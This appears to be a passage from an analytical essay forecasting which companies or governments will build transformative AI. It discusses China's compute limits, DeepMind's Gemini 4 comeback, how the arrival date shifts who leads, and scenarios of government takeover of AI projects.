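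China as a whole might lose less ground, because another developer could release a strong model while Moonshot was still training its own. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. But the rule affects all of these Chinese companies, and domestic chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

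### Google DeepMind's return

Earlier in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Tadepalli recalls that the firm cited departures from DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its computing power. He had also dismissed DeepMind as a contender, mainly because he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead with their better internal models.

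Google then released its Gemini 4 models. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Fable 5.1 and three points below the record. Mantell and Stewart called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 soon scored eight points higher than Argon, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

DeepMind's return narrowed its visible gap with the leader, which is a problem for the view that automated research locks in a lead by making the company with the best AI improve fastest. On that view, the lead should grow. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and AI doubles its speed, while its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the leader has made what would have been 12 months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made six, so the lead has grown to 12 months.

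Another possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic kept more of their progress private, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Google may also have made up for weaker automation with more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPU chips in its third quarter of 2026 as in its second. But much of that hardware probably arrived too late to train Gemini 4, and Google supplies some of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic.

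DeepMind also may not have fallen so far behind. For the spring, Tadepalli compared Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so Gemini 3.5 Flash was a poor measure of the best that DeepMind could build. If DeepMind had a much stronger model in private, it had less catching up to do.

The case is therefore moderate evidence that lock-in had not begun by autumn 2026, and stronger evidence that outsiders can't rank internal models. It is weak evidence about what would happen once a company had a Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI would then do the research instead of helping people do it.

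### How the date affects who leads

If transformative AI arrives soon, today's leading developers will probably build it, because nobody else has time to raise the money, build the data centers and hire the staff. A later arrival would give new companies and state projects time to catch up, governments time to agree on a treaty, and thieves more chances to steal a model.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive eventually and gives it a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it arrives by then, the forecaster gives a 90% chance that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will build it first. If it arrives later, the forecaster puts that chance at 40%. Multiplying these invented numbers gives the following table.

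| Arrival | One of today's three leaders | Someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 36% | 4% | 40% |
| Later | 24% | 36% | 60% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

If new evidence raises the chance of an early arrival from 40% to 70%, the leaders' total rises from 60% to 75%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the companies. If the chance instead falls to 20%, their total falls to 50%. People who disagree about the date should therefore usually disagree about the winner too.

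Learning who will build transformative AI would also change the forecast of when it arrives. If the forecaster learned that none of the three leaders would build it first, the chance of a late arrival would rise from 60% to 90%. Treating the two questions as independent and multiplying the totals (40% × 60%) would wrongly give a 24% chance that one of today's leaders builds it by the end of 2028, instead of 36%.

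Building transformative AI first doesn't guarantee sole control of it. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. If transformative AI arrives early, today's leaders are more likely to be the ones who build it, but they will have less time to improve their security. The State of AI Report predicts that by 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model.

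A late date doesn't necessarily favor China either. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing power will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China ahead in energy and raw materials, roughly level in models, and behind the G7 countries and their partners in chips and cloud computing. China's energy advantage would matter more if chips became plentiful and electricity became the main limit.

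Asia Society questions how much being first would matter, because AI development has no endpoint and competitors can copy what the leader builds. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. That comparison is less reassuring if AI can rapidly improve itself, because the leader could then move far ahead in four years.

### Forecasts of state takeover

*AI 2027* describes a hypothetical Chinese national AI project in 2026. In the scenario, the government merges the country's AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent, and all new chips that China makes or smuggles in go to one Centralized Development Zone, which holds 10% of the world's AI computing power.

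In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this stage of the scenario, "China Wakes Up", did not seem to have happened. They are not China experts, but thought they would probably have heard about a merger. But they still thought their estimate of China's computing power, 12% of the world's total, was reasonable, and it is close to Epoch's figure.

The scenario overestimated how concentrated China's computing power would be. A single project with 10% of the world's computing power could compete with a top American lab, but dozens of companies splitting that amount can't each do so. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

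Few people have published probabilities for a state takeover. Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 9% chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalize AI research. The market had so few traders that this figure is little more than several people's guesses.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of US government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with defense contractors more than outright nationalization. The White House's 2026 agreement with AI companies falls well short of such a project, because it is voluntary and leaves the companies in charge of their models.

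The chance of a government takeover also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If a government had a 5% chance each year of taking over the leading project, the chance would be about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. Any such forecast has to define a takeover, because a government could seize a company, buy a controlling stake, or leave its owners in place and direct its most important work through contracts and classified orders.
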